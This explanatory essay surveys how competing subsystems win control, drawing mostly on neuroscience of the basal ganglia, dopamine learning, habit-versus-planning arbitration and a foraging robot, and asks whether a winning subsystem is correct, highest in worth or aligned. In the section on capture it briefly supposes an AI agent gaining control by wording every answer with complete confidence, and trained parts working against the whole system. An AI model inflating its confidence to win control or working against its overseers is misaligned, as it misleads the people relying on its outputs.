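# Who gets control when internal subsystems compete, and is the winner aligned

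## What does it mean for parts of one system to compete for control?

Parts of a system compete for control when each can drive the system's behaviour but only one can do so at a time. An animal's circuits for eating and for running away both need the same legs. Inside an AI language model, one mechanism may favour a remembered fact while another favours a claim the user has just made, and the model can write only one next word. A program that coordinates several AI agents may receive contradictory answers and can act on only one. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call this problem behaviour switching or decision-making, and robot builders call it action selection.

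A subsystem is a part of a larger system that can propose or drive behaviour; it need not have goals of its own. The arbiter is whatever determines which subsystem gets control. It can be a dedicated circuit, a learned function, or just the way the competing subsystems affect one another. A bid is the signal the arbiter uses to compare subsystems.

### Feeding, drinking and fleeing

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, stated that a selection problem exists whenever two or more systems need the same limited resource at the same time. Muscles are the most obvious such resource, but memory and attention are limited too. Their example is a simplified animal that can feed, drink or escape, but can do only one of these at once. Support for feeding depends partly on the world (whether food is in view) and partly on the body (how low its energy reserves are). They call the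 strength of this support salience, which is one kind of bid. A hungry animal eats until thirst becomes more pressing, it is full, or it has failed to find food for long enough. Even a faint sign of a predator should interrupt a meal.

The three needs have no natural unit in common. One is a shortage of energy, another is a shortage of water, and the third may be a response to a shadow on the grass that could be a predator. An arbiter that gives control to the strongest competitor needs all three on a single scale, which Redgrave and colleagues call a common currency. The needs must also be weighted correctly on that scale. If a small threat registered as weakly as a small thirst, the animal would keep drinking and could be killed. The weights are partly inherited and partly learned from experience.

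Redgrave and colleagues want the contest to end quickly, even when one side has only a slight edge, and they want the losers to stop interfering once it has ended. A winner-take-all rule, which gives all control to the highest bid, achieves both, but it can also make an animal switch between activities too often. Suppose, with invented figures, that hunger stands at 10 and thirst at 9, and that each mouthful or sip lowers its own figure by 2. The animal takes one bite, hunger drops to 8, and thirst is now ahead. It walks to the stream and takes one sip, thirst drops to 7, and hunger leads again. The animal spends the day walking back and forth between food and water.

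This is dithering. The remedy is persistence, in which a feedback loop adds support to whichever behaviour is already under way. With a bonus of 4 for the current behaviour, the same animal eats three mouthfuls before it turns to the water. It takes the second and third even though thirst is now the larger need, so persistence lets a behaviour keep control after the need for another has become stronger. If the bonus were too large, the animal would keep eating while a predator approached.

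Real animals do persist. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, placed mice that were both hungry and thirsty in front of two equally reachable spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. A smell signalled that a reward was available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it got. The researchers compared the choices from 15 mice over 22 sessions with three simple accounts. If one need had strict priority, a mouse would satisfy it completely and then turn to the other. If the larger need always won, the mouse would soon alternate at regular intervals. If choices were random, there would be only short, accidental runs.

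None of the three fitted, because the mice made long runs of the same choice and then switched suddenly, at moments that looked random. The chance of repeating a choice was generally above 80%, and above 90% when the two needs were roughly balanced. The relative size of the needs shifted the odds, but the previous choice was a better predictor of the next one. So "the strongest bid wins" is a simplification even for the choice between feeding and drinking, the usual example.

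### Three designs for an arbiter

The simplest design is a fixed order of priority. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, built a robot's controller in layers. The bottom layer avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, and the one above that makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Brooks planned further layers for making maps and reasoning about objects. A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's signals and substitute its own, but the lower layer keeps running and can steer the robot if the higher one produces nothing in time. This design is fast and needs no common scale for comparing layers, because the designer decides in advance which layer overrides which.

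It is also rigid. Brooks acknowledged that a goal's importance often depends on circumstances. In his example, a robot inspecting railway ties should give leaving the track much higher priority once a train is audible. Redgrave and colleagues objected that a suitable order becomes hard to find as layers are added, and that adult vertebrates seem to choose more flexibly than a pure hierarchy would allow.

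Fixed priority does occur in living things, though. The giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other slugs' eggs, but while it lays its own eggs it releases a hormone that keeps its mouth from moving. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, treats this as a Brooks-style override, in which nothing inside the slug represents the value of eating or not eating.

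In *A suppression hierarchy among competing motor programs drives sequential grooming in Drosophila*, Seeds, Ravbar and colleagues (2014) coated fruit flies in dust and found that they cleaned their eyes first, then the antennae, abdomen, wings and thorax. To find out why, the team engineered flies in which warmth switched on the cleaning of one body part, dusted them, and measured where dust remained. They found that the cleaning programs early in the sequence suppress the later ones. As the eyes become clean, the stimulus for cleaning them fades and the next program takes over. The order of suppression is fixed, but the stimulus for each program rises and falls, and the flies sometimes went back to a part they had already cleaned. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, a later study of the wiring behind this behaviour,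 describes the search for the full circuits as unfinished.

In a second design, mutual inhibition, every competitor sends a damping signal to every other, with no ranking or separate arbiter. A small lead grows because the stronger competitor weakens its rivals, which then damp it less, and soon it is the only one active. Evolution or an engineer can make some competitors harder to beat than others by adjusting the strength of individual links. The drawback is that each of *n* competitors needs a link to every other, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) links.

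The third design is a central switch. Each competitor sends its bid to one device and receives back either support or a block, so *n* competitors need only 2*n* links. Ten competitors need 90 links under mutual inhibition and 20 under a central switch. Adding an eleventh takes 20 more links under mutual inhibition and 2 more under a central switch. The animal with three behaviours needs six links under either design, so the switch saves links only in larger systems. With a hundred competitors, mutual inhibition needs 9,900 links and a central switch needs 200.

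Redgrave and colleagues also favour a separate switch because it makes the system more modular. When selection emerges from the whole network, a change meant to improve one behaviour can also alter which behaviour wins. With a separate switch, each part can change without affecting how the winner is chosen. They propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, are such a switch, though they expect distributed selection elsewhere in the brain and mutual inhibition inside the switch. Prescott, in *Modelling Natural Intelligence*, argues that central selectors may have become unavoidable as brains grew and connections required more resources, whereas jellyfish largely do without specialised selectors.

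These arguments are about wiring and maintenance, and they give no reason to think that a central switch picks better winners. It is also hard to tell from recordings which design a brain is using. In the experiment by Richman and colleagues, about a fifth of the recorded neurons, spread over many regions, carried information about the mouse's next choice before the smell arrived. This could mean that the whole network makes the choice together, or equally that one region makes it and the result spreads.

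### Neural networks, language models and agents

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms needed for the artificial cases. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units arranged in layers, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on examples. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer questions, translate, summarise and write, producing one small piece of text at a time. In a further stage of training, called reinforcement learning or training by reward, a procedure scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An AI agent is a system built around such a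 model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a file store, to pursue a goal through many steps with little human oversight. It may also pass tasks to other agents.

Brooks chose which layers of the robot would override others. In a trained network, the rule that settles conflicts between mechanisms is a by-product of training, so researchers have to discover it afterwards.

### Correct, highest in worth, aligned

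We can ask three separate questions about any subsystem that wins control: whether it is correct, whether it has the highest worth, and whether it is aligned. It is correct if its beliefs or predictions about the matter at hand are true. It has the highest worth if having it in control serves the system's own objective better than having any rival in control. It is aligned if its control serves the goal that the system's designers, users or owner intend.

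When something rustles near a dozing guard dog, some of its circuits support barking, as if at an intruder, and others support going back to sleep. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, shows how to weigh such choices, using the example of an animal that may have heard a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and guarantees safety, while an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories. Running is therefore the better policy whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. At a 2% chance, staying put carries an expected loss of 200 calories, twice the loss from running. For noises right at the 1% threshold, 99 out of 100 flights are unnecessary, but the animal is still behaving as it should.

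Barking has the same structure, since a bark is cheap and an undetected intruder might not be. So the dog barks, and it was a cat. The winning circuits were incorrect, yet they had the highest worth by the dog's own standard. The owner has a baby asleep upstairs and a locked gate, and wants silence unless somebody is actually climbing the wall. By that standard the winner was not aligned. The circuits for sleep would have been correct and aligned, and a dog that always let them win would one day pay for it. (A wild animal has no owner or designer, so for it only the questions of correctness and worth arise.)

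In AI systems, worth and alignment can differ because of goal misspecification. Bengio and colleagues use this term for cases in which the objective that developers specify is an imperfect stand-in for the goal they have in mind. They define alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users or society at large. When the objective is misspecified in this way, even an arbiter that always gave control to the subsystem of highest worth would sometimes pick a misaligned winner, and improving the arbiter would not help.

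Real arbiters fall short of that because they choose based on bids and can't observe worth directly. A subsystem's worth depends on what would happen if it had control, which hasn't happened yet when the arbiter chooses. A system that learns from results later finds out how the winner did, but never observes what the losers would have done in its place.

Spurrett makes a closely related distinction between a proximal currency, the quantity that the choice process uses, and an ultimate currency, the quantity that behaviour actually maximises, such as evolutionary fitness or the satisfaction of the agent's preferences. Bids are in the proximal currency, and worth is in the ultimate one. The two can diverge, as when laboratory animals work for sweeteners that contain no nourishment. Sweetness raises the bid for eating even though the food value that normally comes with it is missing. This is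 a mistake if we take the animal's objective to be nutrition, but not if we take it to be tasting something sweet.

Philosophers also dispute whether a single scale of worth exists. Spurrett lists some who hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that neither is greater and they are not equal, and others who rank certain values so high that no amount of anything else could outweigh them. If the believers in incommensurability are right, then in some contests no contender has the highest worth, but the arbiter will still produce a winner because the muscles have to do one thing or another.

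Capture occurs when a lower-worth subsystem gets control more often than a higher-worth one because it can raise its bid more easily. This is possible because a subsystem's bid can differ from its worth. A circuit that happens to fire strongly can capture control, as can an agent that words every answer with complete confidence. The subsystem need not be trying to gain control, although some alignment theorists worry that trained parts could come to work against the whole. Capture matters more under winner-take-all selection, where a slightly inflated bid can turn a narrow loss into complete control.

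## How do the basal ganglia choose one action?

The basal ganglia select an action mainly by inhibiting movements of every kind and lifting that inhibition for one. Their output comes from two nuclei (clusters of nerve cells), the substantia nigra pars reticulata and the inner part of the globus pallidus. Cells there fire all the time, even when the body is at rest. They inhibit the areas of the midbrain and brainstem that produce movement, and the thalamus, which sends signals back to the cortex. While that inhibition lasts, an action planned in the cortex does not happen.

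*A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) describes how a proposal lifts the inhibition. Proposals arrive from nearly the whole brain at the striatum, one of the circuit's two entrances. Some striatal cells connect straight to the output nuclei and inhibit them, a route called the direct pathway. When these cells fire for drinking, the output cells that were blocking drinking go quiet and the animal can drink.

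Other striatal cells begin the indirect pathway, which has the opposite effect. They inhibit the outer part of the globus pallidus, which normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus. So when these striatal cells fire, the subthalamic nucleus becomes more active. It excites the output nuclei, which then block movement more firmly.

The cortex also connects directly to the subthalamic nucleus, making it the second entrance to the basal ganglia. The subthalamic nucleus connects widely to the output nuclei, whereas the striatum's connections to them are narrowly aimed. A strong proposal to drink therefore raises the inhibition on all actions through the subthalamic nucleus, but lifts it for drinking through the striatum.

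*Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* (Dunovan and Verstynen, 2016) argues that the direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia compete with each other while a decision is forming. Textbooks often treat the direct pathway as a "go" lever and the indirect pathway as a "stop" lever, which the paper argues conflicts with growing evidence. In monkeys, the pathways also overlap heavily. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* (Girard, Lienard and colleagues, 2020) simulates this overlap and finds that the model still selects actions, so selection doesn't depend on keeping the pathways separate.

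### Salience and how dopamine trains it

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001) turned this anatomy into a working model in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I*. Each possible action has its own channel through the circuit, and a single number represents its salience. To select an action, the circuit should give the channel with the largest input the smallest output, since a small output means little inhibition.

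In the version that Prescott and colleagues used, the drive to the output cells of channel *i* is

0.9 × (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) − *D*ᵢ − 0.3 × *P*ᵢ

where *S* is subthalamic activity, *D* is activity in the direct pathway and *P* is activity in the outer pallidum. The sum in brackets is the same for every channel, so it raises the inhibition on all of them equally. *D*ᵢ belongs to one channel alone and lowers the inhibition on that action.

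The sum grows with the number of active channels and could block every action. In Gurney and colleagues' model, what they call the control pathway prevents this. The outer pallidum receives the same widespread excitation as the output nuclei and in turn inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, which limits the total. A later extension of the model added the loop through the thalamus. Once the output nuclei release a channel, its thalamic cells excite the cortex, strengthening the winning salience. This is one way for a brain to produce the persistence that keeps an animal from dithering between food and water.

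In the usual account, dopamine plays a large part in setting salience. It reaches the striatum from a neighbouring nucleus, the substantia nigra pars compacta. Its steady background level makes direct-pathway cells more responsive to their inputs and indirect-pathway cells less responsive. Its brief bursts seem to matter for learning. Molkov, Hamade and colleagues (2016), in *Action selection and reinforcement learning in basal ganglia during reaching movements*, summarise the common theory that dopamine cells signal a prediction error when a reward is larger or smaller than the animal expected.

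The simplest learning rule of this kind is *V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*). Here *V* is the reward the animal expects from an action, *r* is the reward it gets, and *α* sets the speed of learning. With *α* at 0.2 and a reward of 10 each time, an expectation that starts at 0 rises to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88. The error, *r* − *V*, shrinks as *V* approaches *r*. If the same error signal also strengthens the striatal connections that were active just before the reward, the action will have higher salience the next time the animal is in that situation.

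Salience trained in this way is an estimate of worth based on past rewards. It can be wrong when circumstances change faster than the animal learns, or when the reward signal responds to something the animal doesn't need. The 2006 robot experiments did not test this learning, because Prescott and colleagues set the saliences by hand.

### A statistical test in the circuit

*The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions* (Bogacz and Gurney, 2007) analyses mathematically how well this circuit could choose between its inputs if those inputs were good. It starts from experiments in which monkeys watch a cloud of drifting dots and look in the direction most of the dots are moving. Different cells in the visual cortex respond to each direction, but so noisily that the most active cells at a given moment may favour the wrong one. Cells elsewhere in the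 cortex gradually increase their firing, as if they were adding up the evidence over time.

The remaining problem is when to stop adding. The simplest rule acts as soon as any total reaches a fixed level, but it ignores how close the rivals are. A better rule, the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test, works out the probability of each alternative from all the evidence so far and acts when one probability passes a threshold. If *y*ᵢ is the scaled total for alternative *i* and *P*ᵢ its probability, then

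ln *P*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − ln(e^*y*₁ + e^*y*₂ + … + e^*y*ₙ)

Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, and cells can't fire at negative rates, so Bogacz and Gurney reversed the signs. The output of channel *i* becomes −*y*ᵢ plus the long logarithm, and the circuit acts when any channel's output falls low enough. This matches the anatomy, in which the direct pathway supplies −*y*ᵢ as focused inhibition, and the subthalamic nucleus and outer pallidum together supply the logarithm as excitation shared by every channel.

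If three alternatives have totals of 5, 1 and 0, the leader's output is about 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of about 98%. If the runner-up's total were 4 instead of 1, the leader's output would rise to about 0.32 and its probability would drop to 73%, although its own total had not changed. With a threshold of 95%, the circuit would act in the first case and wait for more evidence in the second.

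The test is optimal in the sense that, as the permitted error rate approaches zero, no other procedure with the same error rate decides faster on average. Bogacz and Gurney also simulated a more ordinary case, with ten alternatives and 1% errors. The simple race to a fixed level took 676 milliseconds, and a model in which cortical totals inhibit one another took 628. A basal ganglia model with a simplified outer pallidum took 607 milliseconds at its default settings and 545 after tuning.

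Their theory also made the risky prediction that the firing rate of subthalamic cells should increase exponentially with their input. Few cells in the brain behave this way, but an exponential curve fitted seven sets of published measurements well.

The result holds only if each input carries accumulated evidence for its alternative. The ideal factor for scaling this evidence is the difference between the average evidence for a true and a false alternative, divided by the variance of the noise. A factor that is too large barely slows the decision, and one that is too small still leaves the circuit no slower than the model with cortical inhibition. The result also depends on more restrictive assumptions, namely that exactly one alternative is true, that all are equally likely at the start, and that the animal has already learned which response goes with which stimulus.

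The derivation also assumes normally distributed noise, which allows negative signals that have no clear meaning as nerve activity. *Sequential tests and biologically grounded multi-alternative decision making* (Caballero, Lepora and Gurney, 2011) replaces the normal distribution with one that takes only positive values, and this version needed about a tenth as many samples for the same accuracy.

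Bogacz and Gurney acknowledge that a general solution to action selection would require every brain system that proposes an action to supply accumulated evidence as input. Hunger doesn't seem to meet that condition, since a shortage of energy is not evidence that some hypothesis is true. A test that acts on the most probable hypothesis also ignores the stakes. At a 2% chance of a lion, Nesse's animal should run, but the test would select "no lion". This doesn't matter in the dot task, because the monkey gets its reward for being right. Elsewhere, the salience would have to include how harmful each mistake would be, which the proof of optimality does not cover.

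### A robot with too many urgent needs

Prescott and colleagues tested whether the circuit could control a body by using the model to control a wheeled robot, 6 centimetres across, in a walled arena 55 centimetres square. Small cylinders represented food. The robot could look for a cylinder, pick one up, look for a wall, follow a wall, or put its cylinder down in a lit "nest" corner. Simulated hunger grew until the robot delivered a cylinder, and simulated fear faded as it spent time in the arena.

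Each behaviour's salience was a weighted sum of what the robot's sensors detected, its hunger and its fear. Three behaviours could also add a "busy signal" to their own salience while partway through. For example, with hunger at 0.8 and fear at 0.2 (illustrative values), the weights give picking up a cylinder a salience of 0.72 when one is in front of the robot, and searching 0.35. The robot must back away before lowering its gripper, and it then can't detect the cylinder. Picking up falls to 0.30 and searching rises to 0.59. The busy signal adds 0.78 to picking up, raising it to 1.08, so the robot can finish.

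In five trials of five minutes each, the model fully selected one behaviour and fully blocked the rest on 84.4% of time steps. On 9.7% it only partly released a behaviour, and on 5.9% it selected nothing. On about a tenth of all steps, the current behaviour stayed in control even though another behaviour had higher salience. The robot avoided open space at first, then collected cylinders and carried them to the nest, much as a hungry rat does with food in a new enclosure.

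The researchers then added 0.4 to every salience at every step. This left their order unchanged, so a plain winner-take-all rule would have picked the same winner from each set of bids. The average gap between the winner and its closest rival was slightly larger than before, at 0.173 against 0.154. Yet in five two-minute trials, the robot never completed a foraging sequence. It approached a cylinder, backed away to grasp it, went back to searching, found the same cylinder and began again.

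The busy signal failed. When the cylinder disappeared from the sensors, the bids for searching and picking up were now both strong enough for the circuit to release the two actions together. This overlap weakened the feedback through the thalamus that kept the pick-up routine's internal clock running. The clock reset, the busy signal stopped, and searching won. So the model's choices depend on the overall level of the bids as well as their order, and it works cleanly only when the bids stay within a certain range. A brain built like this needs something to keep its saliences in that range.

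### Selection, urgency or vigour?

All this assumes that the basal ganglia do the selecting, which some researchers dispute. Thura and Cisek proposed in 2017 that the basal ganglia control how urgently an animal commits to a reach target, not which target it picks. In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (2022), Thura, Cabana and colleagues compared activity across brain regions in two monkeys that played a guessing game. Every 200 milliseconds, one of fifteen tokens jumped from a central circle to one of two targets, and the monkey had to reach for the target that would end up with more tokens. It could guess early to save time, since the remaining tokens then jumped faster, or wait and be surer.

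The team recorded 736 neurons, 107 of them in the inner and outer pallidum. Activity in the prefrontal cortex followed the evidence from the tokens, but activity in the pallidum showed no relation to that evidence until the monkey committed to a target, about 280 milliseconds before it moved. Before that commitment, pallidal activity mainly reflected urgency, a signal that grows with time and favours neither target. Thura and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex supplies evidence, the basal ganglia supply urgency, and the competition takes place in the motor areas of the cortex.

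This is a problem for the statistical test. If output activity represents the probability of each alternative, it should shift with every token, long before commitment. Caballero, Humphries and Gurney (2018), in *A probabilistic, distributed, recursive mechanism for decision-making in the brain*, reproduced monkeys' choices in the dot task with a later version of the test, and its internal signals matched recordings from the cortex and striatum. But for the output nuclei, they made only a prediction. The token study's pallidal sample was small, but the pattern remained when the researchers analyzed the same number of cells from every region.

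Even on this account, the basal ganglia would affect which action wins. In some trials, the early tokens favoured the target that turned out to be wrong. A monkey that felt more urgency would commit sooner in such a trial and pick that target, although the urgency favoured neither one.

A related view holds that the circuit mainly controls vigour, the speed and size of movements. Dudman and Krakauer (2016), in *The basal ganglia: from motor commands to the control of vigor*, argue for this view using studies of rodents and primates. Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, combine the two ideas by proposing that a single urgency signal speeds up both the decision and the movement, because an animal that wants the most reward per minute has reason to do both faster.

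Evidence from eye movements supports the selection account better. In *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025) showed three monkeys one object at a time. The monkeys could accept an object by fixing their gaze on it or reject it to see another. Of 129 cells in the substantia nigra's output nucleus, 118 responded to both rewarded and unrewarded objects. The cells generally fired less for objects that brought a reward and more for those that did not. When a different scene reversed which of the same two objects was rewarded, the responses reversed too.

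The rise was about equally large whether the monkey glanced at the bad object and looked away or never looked at it, so it was linked to rejecting the object rather than to a particular eye movement. Blocking excitatory input to part of the nucleus with drugs provided causal evidence that this input helps suppress unwanted glances. Still, accepting or rejecting one object at a time is simpler than choosing among several competing proposals.

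Yoshida, Krauzlis and Hikosaka (2026), in *Parallel basal ganglia and frontal cortical outputs differentially encode context-dependent evaluation*, then compared the same nucleus with the frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps direct gaze. Both connect to the superior colliculus, which drives eye movements. In three monkeys, the output of the basal ganglia tracked an option's rank among those available in that scene. Rank explained this output better than reward size did, or than a measure combining reward size with the drawback of waiting. Activity in the frontal eye field differed sharply between acceptance and rejection.

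These results suggest that the basal ganglia pass on a graded evaluation and that commitment develops partly elsewhere. They don't fit a simple switch, whose output should show the final decision, or a pure urgency signal, which should not distinguish good options from bad. They may disagree with the token experiment because the experiments differed in the nucleus studied, the movement, or whether choices depended on learned values or changing evidence. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by running both tasks in the same animals and nuclei.

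*Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) is a harder challenge to the classic account, on which output activity should pause during a movement. Ruan and Yin recorded from the substantia nigra's output nucleus while mice reached for drops of water, and overall activity rose during the reach. Silencing the cells for 12.5 milliseconds stopped the reach, and a burst of the same length made the paw move faster.

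The rise alone is compatible with selection. In the robot, average output rose to 156% of its idle level whenever the model cleanly selected a behaviour, because stronger inhibition of the four losers outweighed the silence of the winner's channel. Silencing all the cells at once would also release competing movements, which might be enough to spoil a reach. The burst is harder to explain, since extra inhibition should slow the paw. Ruan and Yin suggest that the output stabilises a movement command already under way, but they call this explanation speculative and note that another recent study found that activating these cells impaired reaching.

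The subthalamic nucleus, often described as a brake on action, may also promote it. In *Beyond the Brake*, Yoshida, Krauzlis and Hikosaka (2025) recorded 187 cells there in two monkeys during the accept-or-reject task. About 89% belonged to groups that responded more strongly to the rewarded object, and the researchers interpret these groups as promoting action. Later responses in these groups were associated with slightly slower eye movements. The remaining 21 cells responded more to the unrewarded object, but a second grouping method did not clearly identify them as a distinct group.

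The selection model predicts much of this. In the robot, subthalamic activity rose to 272% of its idle level when a behaviour won, and that rise blocked the losing behaviours. Researchers can't tell from recordings whether cells that fire for accepted objects promote the chosen action or suppress its rivals. To find out, they would have to silence those cells and see whether the chosen action fails or rival actions occur.

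Experiments that directly alter the circuit's activity provide stronger evidence that the basal ganglia select actions. In *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action selection*, Li and Jin (2023) altered activity in each pathway while mice made a trained choice, which changed the action the mice took. The direct pathway's influence on choice was proportional to its activity. The indirect pathway's influence followed an inverted U, so a moderate and a strong change could have opposite effects. Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest how the rival accounts might fit together. In their simulated network, different pathways dominate while the options are still open and while the network commits to one. The basal ganglia can bias which action wins, but the evidence does not show that they alone decide it.

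### What the circuit cannot check

Within its working range, the modelled circuit releases one of the actions bidding for control and holds back the others. It has no separate access to the facts behind the bids. The robot's busy signal was reliable because the researchers had programmed it to come on only while the robot was using its arm. If a fault left the signal on, picking up would keep a salience of 1.08 even with no cylinder nearby, compared with 0.59 for searching. This would be a case of capture, in which the robot kept grasping with nothing there to pick up.

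Gathering more evidence does not help if the evidence is biased, because a constant error accumulates over time, while random noise tends to cancel out. Suppose the true alternative gains 1.0 per step on average and a false one gains 0.8, but a faulty sensor adds 0.3 to the false one. The false alternative's lead then grows by 0.1 per step. With two alternatives and a scaling factor of 1, the average totals would give the false one a probability of about 73% after ten steps and more than 99.99% after a hundred. The output nuclei would then release the wrong action and block the right one, and the selection would be as clean as it is with a working sensor.

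## When does the wrong controller win in animals and people?

The basal ganglia have no way to test whether a bid rests on accurate information, so the quality of their choices depends on the systems that produce the bids. Psychologists distinguish three such systems, two of which are planning and habit. Planning, or model-based control, uses an internal model of the world to predict what an action would lead to and whether the animal currently wants it. Habit, or model-free control, relies on a stored number for how well each action has paid off in the past. A simple way to learn this number is the rule *V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*), which moves the stored number *V* toward the latest payoff *r* by a fraction *α* of the difference. The number does not record what kind of payoff the animal received.

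In Pavlovian control, an animal learns what a cue predicts, but its reaction to the cue is supplied by evolution. Once it learns that a bell predicts food, for example, it reacts to the bell much as it would to the food, by salivating or approaching. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli (2017), in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, note that even sea slugs and fruit flies learn in this way. They also suggest that an animal might keep all three systems because planning reaches goals more reliably but is slow. Planning therefore suits a predator stalking its prey better than it suits the prey, which may have to escape quickly.

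### Rats that work for food they no longer want

Planning and habit usually lead to the same action, so researchers tell them apart by making a reward worthless. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews many such experiments. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenters make the rat stop wanting the pellets, for example by pairing them with illness, and then return it to the lever. No pellets arrive during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new by pressing.

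After moderate training, the rat presses much less. It evidently connects the lever with the pellets, which it no longer wants. After extensive training, it presses about as often as a rat that still likes them. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the same change in people after long practice. Damage to the outer upper part of the striatum keeps overtrained rats sensitive to a reward's loss of value, and damage to one area of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

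Daw and colleagues proposed that when the two systems disagree, the brain uses, for each action, the value from the less uncertain system, even if the other system's value is higher. Uncertainty here means the variance of the estimate, or how widely an action's plausible values are spread given the animal's experience so far.

Planning makes efficient use of experience, because one discovery changes the value of every action that leads up to it. But each step of looking ahead adds some error, since no brain can search every possibility. Habit needs no search, but it learns more slowly, because what the rat learns about the food changes the value of entering the tray first, and only then the value of pressing the lever. In the simulations, planning was less uncertain early in training, but habit became the less uncertain of the two later for the lever press. Planning remained less uncertain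 for entering the tray, which is only one step from the food. The same was true when the rat could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, because it then had less experience with each action.

Real rats show the same exceptions, though the evidence about the tray is weaker. In one experiment, the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of animals.

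The overtrained rat is a mild case of the wrong controller winning. The habit system's stored value for pressing is wrong, because pressing is now worth nothing to the rat. But in the model, the habit system's certainty stays high, because it changes only when the rat acts and experiences the result. Certainty built up over past trials is a poor guide after a change those trials did not include.

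### How reliable is each system?

Habit takes less effort than planning, but the brain would lose that advantage if choosing between them took as much effort as planning. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, used a measure that takes less computation, the size of each system's recent errors. The error for habit is the reward prediction error, *r* − *V*, and the error for planning is the state prediction error, which measures how unexpected the state reached by an action was.

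*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* sets out the calculation. A running average *Ω* follows the size of recent errors:

*Ω* ← *Ω* + *η*(|*δ*| − *Ω*)

Here *δ* is the latest error and *η* is the speed of updating. If *δ*max is the largest possible error, the system's reliability is

*χ* = (*δ*max − *Ω*) / *δ*max

Suppose *δ*max is 1, *η* is 0.2 and the average error is 0.2, which gives a reliability of 0.8. One error of 0.9 raises the average to 0.34 and lowers the reliability to 0.66.

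This shortcut can penalise a system that is right. If a lever pays 1 on a random half of presses and 0 on the rest, a habit system that has learned the value 0.5 is exactly correct, and it need not be uncertain by Daw and colleagues' definition. But every press produces an error of 0.5, above or below the estimate, so the system's reliability settles at 0.5. It could lose control to a system that estimates the lever's value less accurately but makes smaller errors in its own type of prediction.

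In Lee and colleagues' model, control shifts gradually from habit to planning at rate *a* and back at rate *b*. The rate *a* falls as habit becomes more reliable, and *b* falls as planning becomes more reliable. In a stable environment, planning's share of control settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, planning has 75% of the influence and habit has 25%. The model uses these shares to compute a weighted average of the two systems' values, so control is not winner-take-all.

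### Tests of arbitration in people

Dolan and Dayan describe a task that separates planning from habit without making any reward worthless. A player's first choice usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another. For example, the left button might usually open a red room and the right button a blue one. The player presses left, lands in the blue room by rare chance, and wins money there. Habit favours pressing left again because a win followed it, while planning favours pressing right because that usually leads to the blue room.

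In a talk, Daw (2016) showed results from 17 people who each played 201 rounds. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice (*p* < 10⁻⁸), as expected if they chose by habit. But the effect depended on whether they had reached the win by a rare route (*p* < 0.00005), as expected if they planned. People used both habit and planning, but planning influenced their choices less when they had to do another demanding task at the same time.

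Both systems seem to keep producing values while only one controls behaviour. In an experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, people chose between a heavily practised option and one they had to plan for. Activity in one part of the striatum followed the planned value and activity in another the practised value, even for options the person did not choose.

Lee and colleagues used brain imaging to look for the arbiter and found an area low on both sides of the prefrontal cortex where activity followed the reliability of each system. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, repeated the test with 24 people, 22 of them in a scanner. Each participant made two choices in a row to win a coloured token. The cash value of each colour changed from trial to trial, so it was worth planning afresh. In some blocks a choice led to its usual destination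 90% of the time, and in others two destinations were equally likely. The second choice had either two or four options.

When the two possible destinations were equally likely, planning made larger errors and people relied more on habit, as the theory predicts. People planned more when they had four options, except when the destination was also random. The researchers had expected four options to push people towards habit, because planning would be harder. Of the 117 model versions compared, one that combined reliability and complexity fitted the choices best. Activity in the prefrontal area again followed the reliability of both planning and habit, most closely whichever was higher.

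Other imaging studies support parts of this account. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* scanned 28 people and found state prediction errors in the insula and upper prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors in the lower striatum. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* examined how people weigh advice against their own experience, and found related activity that overlapped with Lee and colleagues' area. All of this evidence is correlational, so it shows that activity in the area matches the calculation, but not that the area decides which system gets control.

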